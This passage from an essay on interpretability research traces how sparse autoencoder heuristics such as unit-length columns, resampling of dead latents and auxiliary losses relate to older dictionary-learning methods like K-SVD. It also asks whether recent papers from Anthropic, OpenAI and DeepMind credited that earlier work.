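A large mean vector should also cause fewer problems in pursuit than in a TopK autoencoder, where it can make the same latents rank highest for every input. Once one atom in pursuit points towards the mean, choosing that atom removes most of the mean from the residual, so the remaining rounds compare atoms with what varies between inputs.

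Column length still matters without an encoder. If a column has length $n$, one round of matching pursuit removes a fraction $n^2$ of the residual's component along it. A column of length 0.9 removes 81%, and one longer than $\sqrt{2}$ increases the error. Chanin's code starts the columns at length 1 but doesn't hold them there, and in the SAEs with fewer active latents they became shorter. He wasn't sure whether this shrinkage was a flaw or a useful way to avoid noise. DB-KSVD doesn't need gradient projection, which corrects for Adam's running averages, because it doesn't use Adam.

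Rare features and near-duplicate atoms remain a problem because they come from the data and the dictionary update. Unused atoms may also remain in very wide dictionaries. Chanin was surprised to find no dead latents in any matching-pursuit SAE, even without an auxiliary loss, but he was not sure this would hold above 100,000 latents. A fair test would be to train TopK and matching-pursuit dictionaries without AuxK at a width where most TopK latents die, such as the 2 million latents at which Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% die.

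## Did the authors of these methods know and cite the older work?

The papers that dismiss K-SVD in a sentence show that SAE researchers had heard of it. It is harder to tell whether the people who introduced resampling, unit-length columns and auxiliary losses took them from the older literature. If they cite no source for a method, they may have thought everyone in the field knew it, or they may have worked it out again without knowing that it existed. Telling which happened requires other evidence, such as what else they cite, whom they thank and how they explain why the method works.

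*Transformer visualization via dictionary learning* (Yun, Chen and colleagues, 2021) applied dictionary learning to a language model more than two years before Anthropic published its SAEs. Bruno Olshausen, who helped found the field in the 1990s, was a coauthor. Yet the paper cites neither K-SVD nor Olshausen's own 1996 and 1997 papers with Field, so a missing citation does not show that a paper's authors were unaware of the older work.

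### A dictionary for BERT

Yun and colleagues learned a single dictionary for the hidden vectors from all 12 layers of BERT. They used FISTA, an iterative solver, to compute a nonnegative code for each vector under an L1 penalty, then updated the dictionary with an approximate second-order step. They limited each atom to a length of at most 1, as Mairal and colleagues had done, but cite no source and give no reason for the limit. They call the procedure "typical", which suggests they considered it common knowledge. They describe no rule for replacing unused atoms.

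The method found an atom that matched the word "left" used as a verb. A simple classifier using only this atom's coefficient identified those uses about as well as a version of BERT trained to label parts of speech (F1 scores of 96.5% and 96.3%). Training used 200 vectors in each of 200,000 steps, or 40 million in total, and took about two days on one graphics card. At that speed, training on the 8 billion vectors in Anthropic's 2023 study would have taken more than a year.

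Later authors cite the work of Yun and colleagues but describe it inconsistently. Cunningham and colleagues call their own approach similar to it. Bricken and colleagues write that it found an undercomplete basis, meaning one with fewer directions than dimensions, although Yun and colleagues describe their dictionary as typically overcomplete. Gao and colleagues list it first among papers that applied sparse autoencoders to language models, but it does not use an autoencoder.

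### From a forum post to two research teams

The more direct line to current SAEs began in December 2022 with an interim report, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, by Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI safety company Conjecture. They generated artificial data from known directions and trained an autoencoder on it with an L1 penalty. To their "slight surprise", the decoder columns recovered the directions. They cite Olshausen and Field and two later papers for sparse coding, but cite no source for constraining the decoder columns to unit length.

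They describe dead neurons as a classic problem of ReLU networks, not of dictionary learning. They did not try to revive the dead neurons, but used them to estimate the right dictionary size and penalty. On the artificial data, neurons began to die when either was too large, so the largest settings without deaths were close to the right ones. This method did not help on a small language model, where no neurons died even in the largest dictionaries.

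Cunningham and colleagues, whose work Sharkey supervised, write that they build on this report. Bricken and colleagues call their autoencoder similar to it, and they credit Sharkey's team with focusing on sparse autoencoders while Anthropic was still exploring them as one of several options. Trenton Bricken had commented on the report before its publication, and by June 2023 he had replicated its experiment on artificial data. Both teams therefore drew on the report and cited it, even if Anthropic had begun some of its own work in parallel.

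### What Anthropic credited in 2023

Anthropic's team clearly knew dictionary learning as a field. Bricken and colleagues call their decomposition "not new" and describe the problem as mathematically identical to classic dictionary learning. Many of them had tried traditional algorithms on toy problems and on small networks for handwritten digits. The team also thanks Olshausen for detailed comments on the paper.

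They are less explicit about where the individual heuristics came from. When discussing resampling, they mention the lottery ticket hypothesis and Bricken's earlier findings on why neurons die, but not K-SVD or atom replacement. Their statement of contributions credits Trenton Bricken and Adly Templeton with "introducing" resampling. They name no one when discussing unit-length columns, and they present gradient projection as a fix for a "naive" first attempt.

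The team most likely used unit-length columns because the practice was common knowledge. Classical algorithms usually normalize their atoms, and the team had tried several of them. The reason for normalizing is also easy to see from the loss, and Cunningham and colleagues explain it in a one-sentence footnote without a citation.

Resampling looks more like a rediscovery. Bricken had already seen dying neurons in his research on other neural networks, so he could have known about the problem without learning of it from dictionary learning. Anthropic's lottery-ticket explanation also differs from the one in the K-SVD paper. If the team had started from K-SVD, its choice of the worst-represented vector would have been an obvious baseline, but they report no such comparison.

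However, the team may have come across atom replacement in software such as scikit-learn, though it doesn't say which software it used for its early experiments. Olshausen, who commented on the paper, may well have known the older rule. The evidence only slightly favors rediscovery.

Gradient projection is harder to classify, because Anthropic's team reached an old technique while fixing a new problem, the conflict with Adam.

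### What OpenAI credited in 2024

Gao and colleagues cite the K-SVD paper, but not for atom replacement. In one experiment, they kept a trained autoencoder's choice of active latents on each input and recomputed only the latents' strengths. They note that K-SVD and two other methods had already used this kind of refinement.

Two more papers in their reference list had dealt with units that go unused. They credit Makhzani and Frey with the TopK rule and with observing that reconstruction improves if slightly more latents are active after training than during it. They cite Shazeer and colleagues for mixture-of-experts layers, which they hope could reduce the compute needed to train autoencoders. But their discussion of how to prevent dead latents cites Anthropic's recent publications and mentions neither these two papers nor K-SVD.

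Gao and colleagues describe AuxK as similar to ghost gradients. They note that Anthropic had presented the same tied initialization strategy in concurrent work. The two teams published it about two months apart, which is consistent with independent discovery. But Gao and colleagues thank several Anthropic researchers for discussions and Trenton Bricken for feedback on a draft, so the idea could have passed between the teams in conversation, in either direction.

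They follow Bricken and colleagues in using unit-length columns and gradient projection, as do researchers at Google DeepMind. In *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024) trace the word "dictionary" to a 1993 paper by Mallat and Zhang but credit the unit-length constraint to Anthropic's 2023 paper. Both teams accurately cite where they got the method, but their citations make a convention at least twenty years old appear to date from 2023. A reader who follows the citation to Anthropic's paper finds no earlier researchers named in that paper's text.

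| Heuristic | Credit in the SAE papers | Older counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Unit-length columns | No one named in 2022 or 2023; Bricken and colleagues from 2024 | Constraint on each column, by 2003 |
| Gradient projection | No one named in 2023; Bricken and colleagues from 2024 | Updates that keep atoms on the sphere, by 2006 |
| Resampling | Bricken and Templeton, as its inventors | Atom replacement in K-SVD, 2006 |
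| TopK | Makhzani and Frey | The same paper |
| AuxK | Ghost gradients | Pali and Schnass's learned candidates |
| Tied initialization | Concurrent work at Anthropic | None, because an atom has only one vector |

### What happened to the name "ghost grads"

Much of this work appeared outside journals and conferences. Gao and colleagues cite six posts from the AI Alignment Forum and six publications from Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread. Some of these are full papers, while others are short notes that later notes revised.

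Anthropic proposed ghost gradients in a January 2024 note and had revised its view of them in two later notes by the end of March. In June, Gao and colleagues cited only the January note. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, trained autoencoders with "an auxiliary loss known as Ghost Grads" and cited the same note.

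Minegishi and colleagues give no formula where they introduce the loss, and its name could now mean Anthropic's original loss, DeepMind's rescaled version or, used loosely, a loss like AuxK. They also credit tied initialization to OpenAI alone, omitting Anthropic's concurrent version.

A reader who reviewed the Conjecture report on the forum got the chronology wrong. The report had come out ten months before Anthropic's paper. The reader apologized after another commenter pointed out that neither the report nor the work of Cunningham's team could reasonably count as a reproduction of Anthropic's results.

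Sharkey later defended publishing "quick, scrappy results". He estimated that the report had saved the field between 0.1 and 4 months, and he saw its use by two teams as partial support for the policy. He regretted including a tentative estimate that a small language model had more than 100,000 features, because he felt many readers had made too much of it. The early release probably helped, since both teams could build on the method within a year. The drawback was mainly for later readers, who had to work out which version of a claim still stood.

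### How fair is the charge of rediscovery?

SAE researchers do credit earlier work on dictionary learning in general. Templeton and colleagues call it a standard method for problems like theirs and trace it to Olshausen and Field. Tang and colleagues credit K-SVD with establishing foundational methods. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024) traces the history to the 1990s and describes the theory of SAEs as less developed than that of coding with a fixed dictionary.

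SAE researchers also have a reason for replacing the older algorithms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes SAEs as a modern algorithm for the same problem and argues that searching for a separate code for every vector does not scale to modern language models. Even where that is true, it only justifies using an encoder, since rules for choosing a replacement vector or removing duplicates also work with an encoder.

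The charge has more force for smaller ideas. An L1 penalty makes an autoencoder underestimate how strongly its latents should fire, an effect called shrinkage. If the correct value is 2 and the penalty has weight 1, training minimizes

$$(2 - x)^2 + x$$

and settles on $x = 1.5$. A commenter on the Conjecture report worked out this example after reading Sharkey's retrospective, having previously thought that an L1 penalty was exactly right for sparse reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues cite a 2024 forum post by Wright and Sharkey for shrinkage. Gao and colleagues cite that post too, but they trace the property to Tibshirani's 1996 paper on regression with an L1 penalty.

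Gao and colleagues found a similar overlap among activation functions. ProLU, which Glen Taggart proposed for SAEs in 2024, sets every value below a positive threshold to zero. They point out that the same function was already called TRec in 2014 and JumpReLU in 2019. Both cases show how easily an old result can be dated to a later paper, though the later authors may have known the earlier work.

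Weak links to the older literature also affected which experiments people ran. Cunningham and colleagues compared their features with single neurons, random directions and two standard matrix decompositions, but not with features from any classical dictionary learning algorithm. Discussing K-SVD alongside resampling would have suggested a test in which the worst-represented input replaces a dead latent. That test would have needed almost no extra code, because resampling already computes the losses.
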